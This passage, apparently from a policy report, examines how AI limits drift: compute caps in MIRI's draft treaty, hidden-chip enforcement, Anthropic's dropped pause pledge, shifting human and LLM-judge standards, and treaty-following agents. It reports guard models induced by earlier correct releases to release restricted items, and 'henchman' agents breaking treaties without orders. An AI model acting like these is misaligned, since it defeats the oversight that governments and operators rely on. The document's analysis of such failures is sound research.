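| MIRI, matching existing models | 60 times | 216,000 times too high |

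The estimates differ so much partly because companies often keep their training computation secret, so researchers have few data points. Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that save more computation the larger the training run. If so, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the progress that makes its cap less effective. But Epoch AI points out that the result extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller, and that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

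American stock exchanges had the opposite problem with their 250-point trigger, which became too sensitive as prices rose. They could fix it with a formula because everyone knows the level of the index. Nobody can observe how much computation a dangerous model would take, so a formula that lowered an AI cap every quarter would rest on a guess about how fast that amount was falling. If the guess were too low, the cap would still become too lax, and if it were too high, the treaty would soon ban harmless work.

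A margin of safety delays the point at which a cap becomes too high. A cap set at a tenth of the dangerous level stays below it for about two years if that level falls threefold a year, one year if it falls tenfold, and seven months if it falls fiftyfold.

### The enforcement breaking point

Each time a treaty lowers its cap on computing power, smaller facilities become able to break it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how low the cap can go before enforcement fails. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. A measure's enforcement breaking point is the amount of computing power below which the measure no longer does its task.

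They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible as the cap falls, although the cost would rise as more people became able to break the rule. Inspectors who already watch a chip can keep watching it whatever the cap is, and a handful of factories will probably dominate chip production for some years. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the cap falls. The table combines their descriptions of facilities with the time each would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft. Sizes are in H100s, an Nvidia chip that the drafts use as a unit of computing power. The times are scaled from Scher and colleagues' calculation that 16 H100s would need two years, on the assumption that large clusters work as efficiently as small ones.

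| Hidden facility | What an observer would see | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling equipment far too big for the building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection of data centres that aren't deliberately hidden starts to fail below roughly 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. Below that size, the cooling no longer looks unusual and there are more places to check. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as the smallest of these. A small site also has fewer employees who might talk and leaves fewer permits and sales records. Some detection methods require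 the suspected country's cooperation. Its government can refuse to allow overflights by aircraft or to hand over electricity records, though it cannot keep satellites away. If the owner hides the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice.

The figure of 10,000 rests on a single open study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the chips for a hidden site may well exist already. Researchers using public data could trace nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to a company, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after a fuller search.

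MIRI's draft requires owners to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s, a limit about 600 times lower than this breaking point. For clusters between those two sizes, the treaty would depend on honest declarations, paperwork and informants. Scher and colleagues accept that finding clusters of fewer than 100 H100s may be quite difficult. They chose 16 partly because that many chips would need two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. If methods improve threefold a year, then after three years those 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in 27 days. To restore the original two years, the limit would have to fall to about 0.6 of a chip, so the treaty would have to cover single chips.

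For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues call this unfortunate but necessary, because otherwise ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they do not think governments should monitor people's home computers. A research ban is much harder to define than a limit on the number of operations, and it covers ideas that people can develop on a whiteboard.

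### What MIRI's draft lets a council change

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models with more than 10²³. Permitted runs above 10²² need advance reporting and oversight, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The main limit is deliberately strict, and DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it threefold. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would set the ban at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher, which suggests little agreement about where danger begins.

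MIRI has published two versions with different rules for changing these numbers. One is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the other is in the 2025 paper.

| | Website version | Paper version |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China, at first |
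| Emergency change to a training cap, the cluster limit or the limits on research | The director-general alone, for 30 days | The same, subject to a veto by either council member |
| Making the change last | A majority of the members voting | Agreement of every council member |
| Changing the treaty's purposes or governing rules | An amendment to which no state objects | An amendment that every council member supports |

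The website version of If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets a council majority change definitions and methods throughout the working parts of the treaty. These include the training caps, the cluster size above which owners must declare their hardware, the ways of checking what chips do, and the line between permitted and forbidden research. Exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology need a two-thirds majority. Fundamental changes to an article's purpose or to the voting rules need an amendment, which is considered only if a third of the member states agree. Every state must then accept the amendment, unless the council recommends it, in which case it passes if no state rejects it within 90 days. A single state can block an amendment under either procedure.

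The argument for letting a small body act quickly is that a fixed cap soon goes out of date. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, by which time a fixed cap could be 8 to 125,000 times too high. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The usual process for amending a treaty is far too slow to keep up with such changes. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has never been amended. Barnett adds that nobody will recognise the point of no return when it arrives, so a body that waits for clear evidence may act too late.

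The argument against is that these numbers also affect when states may use force. Under the website version, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. States may respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. Ten council members make a quorum, so six governments could lower the cap and turn another country's lawful training run into a presumed attempt to build superintelligence. The director-general alone could lower it for a month. The force would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the council reviews that only afterwards.

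States that lost such a vote might also never see the evidence for it. The treaty's agency would test new models to decide whether the thresholds need to change, and it would be allowed, but not required, to give governments a summary of the results. A government facing a stricter cap would be in much the same position as those asked to believe the American accusation about Lop Nur.

Scher and colleagues recognize the danger and support careful review because "overzealous actors could, if left unchecked, impose misguided restrictions" on the public. They answer the broader objection that such a treaty could help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, since it may leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. That is a reason to prefer some treaty to none, but it does not justify giving six governments this power when a different voting rule might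 achieve the same end.

The paper's version removes the risk of a hostile majority, at least for the United States and China. All other countries lose their say, because those two governments could amend the treaty without them. It also creates a new weakness, because if the two disagree about lowering a cap, the emergency change lapses after 30 days and the old cap returns, laxer in effect than when they adopted it. Under the Iran snapback, by contrast, deadlock brought back the stricter rule. Drafters could copy that by making an emergency cut permanent unless the council votes to reverse it, but then one member could veto the reversal of a mistaken cut.

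The 30-day emergency power is the most defensible part of both versions, because it allows a fast response and forces a wider decision soon afterwards. It would be safer if exceeding a temporary cap could lead to an order to stop training but not to a military strike.

### Inspectors who watch from a distance

Limits on AI development have to be checked, and older treaties offer some guidance on how. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that international inspection bodies used remote monitoring, such as permanently running cameras and electronic seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting one another. They conclude that an AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring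 of computing as the main method and visits as a backup.

The comparison describes what treaties provided for, so a high rate of remote monitoring does not show that it catches more cheats. International bodies also tend to inspect different things, since they serve treaties with many members and hundreds of declared sites, where cameras save a lot of travel. Two rivals may prefer to send their own people.

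The study describes other limits to the analogy. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is almost enough to prove a violation, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors at the existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while people who understand the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million in industry. The rules that chemical weapons inspectors adopted in 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection methods, like the caps, would need constant revision.

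Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual patterns of computing to trigger inspections automatically, because governments tend not to accuse a country with a powerful protector. Automatic inspections would remove a real obstacle, but the inspectors would need a good idea of what normal computing looks like. The test-ban network's operators have had decades to learn what earthquakes look like, and their screening program still leaves about 14 events a day that it can't rule out.

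### When a company writes its own limit

With no treaty in place, companies have written many of the limits on AI development themselves. Their safety policies usually set capability thresholds, such as whether a model can give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards the company must have before it goes further. Testing capabilities directly avoids the problem of a computation cap that loosens every year. But the company also chooses the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy.

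Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first such policy in 2023. The policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. On this view, the strictest measures make sense only if the whole industry adopts them.

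The argument about competition has some merit, since a pause by one company would do little to slow the others. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to stop regardless of what competitors do matters most when they continue.

Anthropic made the change openly, so anyone could compare the old and new policies. But the company did not need anyone else's consent, so outsiders could object only afterwards. Under either version of MIRI's draft, a government that wanted a looser cap would first have to persuade at least one other government.

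## How the standards of human and AI judges shift

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by openly rewriting its policy. A rule can also change in practice while its text stays the same, because whoever applies it starts to apply it differently. This is one of the four sources of drift. Psychologists have produced this shift in people within a single sitting. Language models used as judges shift too, mostly for other reasons.

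### People widen a category when clear cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue. The students decided whether each dot was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed the same for one group and fell in steps to 6 per cent for the other. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The first group judged the last 200 dots just as it had judged the first 200.

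The same thing happened when students classified computer-generated faces as a threat or not, and when they played members of an ethics board judging proposals for scientific experiments. Earlier raters had found some of the proposals ambiguous, such as one to give people a plant as a natural remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

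| Question | People | Trials | Share of clear targets | Size of shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | 12.5 (8.9 to 16.1) |
| Is this face a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50% to 6% | 4.8 (3.1 to 6.5) |
| Should this study go ahead? | 84 | 240 | 33% to 4% | 5.1 (3.1 to 7.1) |

The last column gives a coefficient from a statistical model that measures how far the two groups diverged over the trials in how they turned colour, expression or ethics into a yes-or-no answer. The coefficient isn't a percentage, and the rows use different scales, so the dots did not necessarily produce the largest shift. All three intervals are far from zero.

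Levari and colleagues could not prevent the shift by telling people that blue dots would become less common, or by asking them to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again. When the researchers also offered $10 to the five most consistent participants, the effect was about 30 per cent weaker, with a coefficient of 15.3 compared with 22.0 for people who had received neither the request nor the offer. A larger or more certain reward might do better, but few inspectors earn a bonus for consistency. An abrupt drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

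An enforcer that reduces serious violations could therefore obscure its success by reporting more borderline cases. Suppose an inspector sees 300 serious cases and 200 borderline ones in a year, and reports all the serious cases and a quarter of the borderline ones, for a total of 350 violations. Some years later there are 100 serious cases and still 200 borderline ones, but the inspector now reports 60 per cent of the borderline ones, for a total of 220. Serious cases have fallen by two-thirds, but reported violations have fallen by only a little more than a third, and some people now face a penalty for conduct that was previously acceptable.

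### Feedback reverses the shift

Research on airport security and medical screening had long found the opposite. When people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives, they missed a much higher proportion of them once the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50 to 2 per cent. People became more reluctant to report a weapon.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that how people's judgments shift depends largely on whether they are told if they were right. They repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people, each of whom judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. The share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 per cent after the first 200. Without feedback, people called more dots blue, as in the earlier study. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue,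 including some of the bluest. In a pilot, the shift without feedback was medium-sized, at 0.6 standard deviations, and the opposite shift with feedback was twice as large.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people monitor. Without it, people notice only that they keep answering no, suspect that they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and compensate by answering yes more often. With feedback, they notice their mistakes, which are mostly false alarms when blue dots are rare. Someone who misjudges a tenth of the blue dots and a tenth of the others makes 5 misses and 5 false alarms in 100 trials if half the dots are blue. If only 10 are blue, the same person makes 1 miss and 9 false alarms, and the natural correction is to answer yes less often.

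The widening without feedback is also less reliable than the first study suggests. Lyu and colleagues tested people with rounded and bumpy shapes and found it only in those who had not just finished the round with feedback. They also cite work in which fingerprint examiners showed no shift without feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found at most a weak widening that could have been due to chance. Studies have more consistently found the reluctance to say yes when feedback is available.

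Most enforcers get little feedback of this kind. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, points out that nobody would need to check a document already known to be genuine or fake. In that study, feedback did not help people catch rare fakes and contributed to the errors. Feedback in real enforcement is also one-sided. Drivers may appeal unfair fines but won't report escaping deserved ones, so an enforcer that learns only from appeals gets information about its false alarms but almost never about its misses.

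### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a shift towards tolerance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. They studied the damage and decided that the joint still had enough margin, so the flights continued. Later flights had more damage, and each time the engineers and managers widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

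On 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters advised against launching it in unusually cold weather. NASA officials disputed their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. Challenger broke apart the next day, 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Her main finding was that people had mostly followed the rules. They analysed each anomaly, recorded it and took it through the official reviews, so no single decision looked like a departure from the standard. Each accepted flaw then became the baseline for judging the next.

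Levari and colleagues found that people narrow a category when examples of it become more common, which may seem to fit NASA's growing tolerance for damage to the shuttle's O-rings as that damage became more common. The resemblance may be superficial, since NASA's engineers argued from test data over several years, while the students in Levari's study answered within seconds. Feedback from earlier flights probably explains more of the 'growing tolerance. Each safe landing seemed to confirm the previous decision to launch, although it didn't show how close the joint had come to failing. Vaughan reconstructed one organisation's history after the Challenger disaster, so her account explains how tolerance can grow but not how often it does.

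### Language models as judges

An AI judge is a language model that decides whether a case breaks a written rule, or how well a piece of work meets a standard. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that read a policy written by the user and decide whether a piece of content breaks it. OpenAI said it already used a similar internal tool to check what people make with its image and video generators. Other AI judges grade work. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every main-track submission to its 2026 meeting an AI-written review alongside the human ones.

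*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that these models' judgements about whether somebody had broken a rule depended on both the rule's text and its purpose, as people's judgements do. On one set of cases, the models leaned towards the text. Rewording the instructions or the answer scale changed their answers somewhat, but both text and purpose still mattered. An AI judge might therefore handle Fuller's truck on a pedestal better than a fixed test for "vehicle" would. These results don't show whether it would give the same answer next year.

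A model that judges each case in a new session has no memory of earlier cases, so it can't react when violations become rare. It can react if the cases share a session. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) examined models acting as guards, which decide whether to release or hold back each item in a queue. In short queues, correctly releasing one item that resembled a restricted one made every model more likely to release the restricted one too. Three more such items added little, but the effect lasted even when several ordinary items came between the precedent and the restricted item. The effect was stronger when those two were more alike, for example when a permitted refund was close in value to a forbidden one. Deleting the earlier decision from the record removed some or most of the effect. These models shifted after a single correct decision, whereas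 NASA's managers reasoned from one accepted flaw to the next over years.

### What happens when the model is replaced

Companies often replace their models. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. An operator can keep the written rule, the instructions and the pass mark unchanged and still get different verdicts from a new version.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) isolated this effect by having old and new versions of three openly available models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They assumed a user would select the best 30 per cent.

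| Replacement | Average shift | Selected set that changed | Change beyond that from rerunning the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The most striking figure, 59 per cent for Mistral, overstates the effect of the replacement, because running the same Mistral version twice changed about 45 per cent of the set. The old version was erratic, and the new one gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, so the choice among them was largely arbitrary. Gemma is better evidence that a new version can change the verdicts. Its average barely moved, but the new version was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. That was probably an improvement, since the new version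 was also far better at separating sound test proposals from flawed ones. Even so, people near the cutoff would have received a different decision for the same work.

Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a short formula:

score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*)

Here *z* is the judge's assessment of the work on each criterion, *w* is the weight it gives each criterion, *b* is its general leniency, and *g* converts the result into a mark. If only *b* changes, as it mostly did for Qwen, all cases move up or down together. If *w* changes, as Gemma's results suggest, the ranking of some cases changes, and adjusting the pass mark can't restore it. If *g* flattens, as it did for Mistral, different cases get the same mark. The new Mistral version could still write a specific explanation for each proposal and list its defects, so a supervisor who read only the explanations might not have noticed that the scores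 had become useless.

Giving both versions the same additional facts about each proposal did not bring their scores much closer, so differences in knowledge were not the main cause. Zhang and Yang also compared two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and its replacement, GPT-5.5. The newer model was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and in about a third of cases the two disagreed on whether a proposal passed.

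*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found larger changes. Models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before anyone knew which papers it would accept. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured acceptance for 62 per cent and Opus 5.5 for 10 per cent. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68 per cent with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15 per cent with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Rerunning one version on a smaller sample changed the verdict on at most five papers, so chance can't explain these shifts. The two Opus versions still differed by 79 percentage points when both were told to favour acceptance for about 30 per cent of papers.

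To find out where in the process the change arose, Guo removed the scores from the critiques and had each version of the model rate critiques written by both versions. Replacing the older critiques with the newer ones lowered the share of accepted papers by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. The newer Opus critiques listed about 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older ones. Another model checked a sample of these weaknesses against the papers and found support for more than 80 per cent of those from either version. Much of the new severity therefore came from finding more faults, most of them apparently real. A more thorough inspector would likewise fail some people who had passed every earlier inspection.

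Replacing a model with a newer version can make marking harsher or more lenient. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. All five replacements changed the average mark by more than chance would explain. Two made the marking more lenient, by 45 and 125 points, and three made it harsher, by 19, 71 and 133. With the largest change, a school that updated its model would have seen its pupils' marks fall sharply even if their writing had not got worse.

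Differences between models were larger still. The harshest of the 12 gave marks 219 points lower on average than the most lenient, yet all 12 agreed about equally well with human markers on which essays were better. Choosing a judge by that kind of agreement would therefore not have revealed the difference in severity. At a pass mark of 600, one model failed 56 per cent of all the essays even though their human marks were high enough to pass.

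An operator could avoid these changes by keeping the old model, but only while its provider still offers it. One of Sunkavalli's 12 models became unavailable during the study when its provider restricted access. Proof-carrying contracts, in which the parties choose a model when they sign, would have the same problem if the contract lasted longer than the model was available.

### Telling a changed judge from changed behaviour

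London's speeding notices nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023, and nobody could tell from the total alone whether drivers or enforcement had changed. An operator has the same problem when an AI judge reports more violations. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this with anchors, a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores some of them at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

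The gap also varies by chance, so the method needs a way to decide when a movement is large enough. Li's test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on every rescored anchor that the judge has become harsher. Let *q* be the average gap at the start and *g* the gap on the latest anchor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The test multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(*q* − *g*)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the result is known. A second series of bets, with the sign reversed, looks for greater leniency. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair and the stake does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however often anyone looks.

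Suppose the judge becomes harsher and *g* falls 0.1 below *q* on every anchor. If λ is 1, the stake grows by 10 per cent per anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors. If the judge rescores one anchor for every five ordinary cases, that takes 245 ordinary cases. Real scores vary, so detection usually takes longer.

A second test checks the ordinary cases for a fall in quality. If only that test raises an alarm, it indicates that the system under evaluation has become worse. If the anchors raise an alarm first or soon afterwards, it indicates that the judge has changed and the other alarm can't be trusted.

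Li tried this on simulated streams of 1,200 items with real scores from AI judges. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. It never attributed this change to the system, although partly because the new judge was more lenient and the second test can detect only falls in quality. Giving the same judge stricter instructions was a harder case, because it made the system look worse. With a long enough wait for the anchors, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

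A common alternative is to compare recent scores with the old average repeatedly and raise an alarm whenever a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. On chatbot answers, this method raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed. Twenty independent checks at that threshold would produce at least one false alarm 64 per cent of the time, and a monitor that checks after every item makes far more than twenty.

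The method needs enough anchors to work reliably. When Li used 50 anchors instead of 200 and rescored one for every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the system in 48 of 60 runs. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays would usually detect four of the five version changes, but that detecting the smallest would take about 100. The method also assumes that the human labels stay correct. If the world changes and a label no longer fits, a judge that still applies the old standard will pass the test.

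### From grading to enforcement

Zhang and Yang, Guo, Sunkavalli and Li all studied grading. Much graded work is of middling quality, so a small change in severity moves many cases across the line. An enforcer that compares a date with a deadline has few cases near the line, so a new model is unlikely to change half its verdicts. Results may not even carry over from one kind of grading to another. The Mistral version that gave nearly every research proposal the same score could still distinguish good code from bad.

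But when violations are rare, a much smaller shift can add many false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 events with 10 violations, the looser threshold produced about 90 more false alarms than the stricter one. A new judge could have the same effect if its verdicts differed from the old judge's in fewer than one case in a hundred.

Graders can also correct for shifting standards by selecting a fixed share of papers. When Guo had each version select its own top 30 per cent, the two Opus versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when each applied its raw ratings. A conference can select this way because its places are limited, but a regulator can't declare the worst 30 per cent of firms guilty every year, since each firm is entitled to be judged on its own conduct.

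### Judges that keep to the old rule

An AI judge can also fail to change when it should. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a task much closer to enforcement, deciding whether a user's request was unsafe under a written policy. They then changed the policy. Under one new version, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Another classified even neutral questions about a sensitive subject, such as where to find resources on self-harm, as unsafe.

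The new policies should have changed more than 15 per cent of the verdicts on requests in four languages, but the judges changed about 5 per cent. They were also about as accurate on the original policy without seeing it. Their accuracy had come mostly from a notion of safety learned in training, which happened to match the original policy.

The judges partly understood the new instructions. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" but kept the definitions the same, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still too few. Most could also apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. But some, including the Claude models, misjudged 15 to 45 per cent of requests that were dangerous in the ordinary sense and had nothing to do with sport.

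New information about a case had a similarly limited effect. Explanations helped the judges more when a request contained slang that had appeared after their training, raising their accuracy score by about a tenth on average. When they already knew the words, they rarely changed their verdicts. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced, so current judges may be more flexible.

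A treaty council or legislature could revise a rule openly and by the correct procedure, and the AI judge might still apply something close to the old one. Tests on the old rule would not reveal this in advance, because a judge that had never read that rule could pass them. The judge's standard might then change abruptly when the operator installed a new model, at a time unrelated to the revision.

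### When harmful cases are rare

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, studied how the share of harmful material affects detection. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences in a single request and asked three small models, all far weaker than current ones, to list the harmful sentences. The harmful share ranged from 5 to 50 per cent, and the models did poorly when it was low. In their summary, Ghorbanpour and Fraser say the models performed best at about 25 per cent, but in their detailed results they describe one model, Llama 3, as continuing to improve as the share rose.

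Part of that improvement is arithmetic. When violations are common, a larger share of alarms is real even if the judge is no better. But Llama 3 also found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences, which arithmetic alone can't explain. Longer requests made all three models miss more harmful sentences.

The experiment with the dots changed the share over time, but none of these studies of AI judges made violations gradually rarer over a long run of cases. They therefore do not show whether a model that can see its earlier verdicts would widen its category as people do.

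The number of cases judged at once also mattered. When Llama 3 judged sentences from a hate-speech collection one at a time, it flagged 71 per cent as hateful, although the true share was 38 per cent. When it judged many sentences together, it flagged a share closer to the true one but missed more of the hateful sentences. An operator who starts batching messages to save money may therefore change what counts as a violation, even if the model and the written policy stay the same.

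## Proposals for AI systems that hold states to agreements

Some researchers want AI systems to hold governments to their agreements. An AI agent that works for a government could refuse any order that would break that government's own treaty. Rival governments could also give an AI system the power to detect breaches by any of them and punish the offender. This second approach would require a system able to overcome the strongest country it polices, whereas an agent that only refuses orders needs no power over anyone else.

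### An agent that refuses orders

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes the refusing agent in detail. This agent would loyally follow its government's instructions unless an action would violate a treaty chosen in advance. Maas and Olasunkanmi adapted the idea from law-following AI, in which an agent serves its user but refuses to break the law. Law-following AI is the subject of the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

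The proposal responds to the risk of an AI agent that is loyal to a government but indifferent to law, which Maas and Olasunkanmi call a henchman. Such an agent might break a treaty without orders because the breach helped its government, and other countries could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach and was denying it. A government that meant to keep its word would then struggle to prove it. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution, but a henchman lacks these restraints. In experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, machines went along with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

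AI companies already train models to follow a published document that describes how they should behave. A treaty could serve the same purpose. The agent would have no legal duties of its own and no fear of punishment. It would check whether the treaty allows an action, not what a breach would cost the government, because an agent that only weighed the likely penalties would break the treaty whenever that paid. Before it accepted a goal or took a step towards one, it would work through the following checks in writing:

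1. **Issue.** It looks for anything in the goal or the plan that the treaty might forbid.
2. **Reading.** It finds the relevant clause and works out what the clause could plausibly mean.
3. **Further sources.** If the text leaves doubt, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal, and ranks the possible readings.
4. **Risk.** It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with a level of legal risk that the parties have accepted.
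5. **Decision.** It goes ahead if the risk is low enough. Otherwise it refuses and may suggest another way to reach the goal.

The accepted level of risk is a threshold applied to each action, so even a low level can permit many breaches in total. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 decisions a year, a figure within the range Maas and Olasunkanmi mention, and 1 per cent of them are doubtful under the treaty. If each of those 1,000 actions has a 5 per cent chance of being a breach, and the parties accept a risk of 5 per cent, the agent will commit about 50 breaches a year. If they accept only 4 per cent, the agent will refuse all 1,000 actions, which prevents those breaches but also blocks about 950 lawful actions.

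### Reading a treaty under the Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention of 1969 sets out general rules for interpreting treaties, and these rules do not require the interpreter to be human. They apply even to countries that never joined the convention, such as the United States, because they restate customary law.

Suppose two countries agree that their AI agents will not "attack" each other's critical infrastructure. One government then tells its agent to plant dormant code in the other's power grid, for use only if war breaks out. The agent has to decide whether planting the code counts as an attack.

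| What the interpreter considers | How it might apply to the dormant code |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning of the words | "Attack" suggests harm, and the code has not harmed anyone yet |
| Context, such as other clauses and annexes | A separate clause on spying may imply that an attack is worse than an intrusion |
| The treaty's object and purpose | If the aim was to end the fear of sudden blackouts, the code defeats it |
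| Later agreements and practice | How both governments have treated such code since they signed |
| Other international law that binds both | General rules against interfering in another country's affairs |
| Negotiating records, if the meaning is still unclear or the result absurd | The negotiators may have considered a ban on dormant code and dropped it |

The rule about purpose requires the agent to read a treaty in light of what it is meant to achieve, as Fuller thought every interpreter must. It also makes drafting important, because a treaty that lists forbidden acts without explaining why they are forbidden leaves room for an agent to find a way around the list.

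Later practice can change what counts as a violation without any change in the treaty's text. Suppose that when the treaty begins, both countries plant dormant code and neither calls it a breach. The agent could then reasonably plant such code if ordered to. Over the next ten years, each government finds dormant code in its own grid and protests that the other has broken the treaty. Each time, the accused government accepts the complaint, removes the code and forbids its forces to plant more. Their practice now shows that both take "attack" to include dormant code, so the agent must refuse an order it would once have carried out. The meaning has drifted, since nobody has amended the treaty, but the drift is lawful because both parties took part in it. If one government had protested while the other carried on as before, they would not have agreed on a new meaning, and the question would still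 be open.

An agent can follow a change in what counts as a violation only if it has an accurate record of what the governments did. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that it would need frequent retraining or a database of the parties' later agreements and practice. Somebody might also falsify the record. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day in 2025, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A similar campaign could invent a history of how countries had applied a treaty. Agents could avoid much of this risk by relying only on authenticated records, provided the parties agreed on who authenticates them.

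Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest that the agents' own decisions might count as evidence of practice. These decisions would be so numerous, and all recorded, that a few forgeries could hardly outweigh them. They admit this is contentious. It could also be dangerous, because an agent's repeated mistake would become evidence that the mistake was correct, and a new model version that interpreted "attack" a little differently could alter the treaty simply because it made so many decisions.

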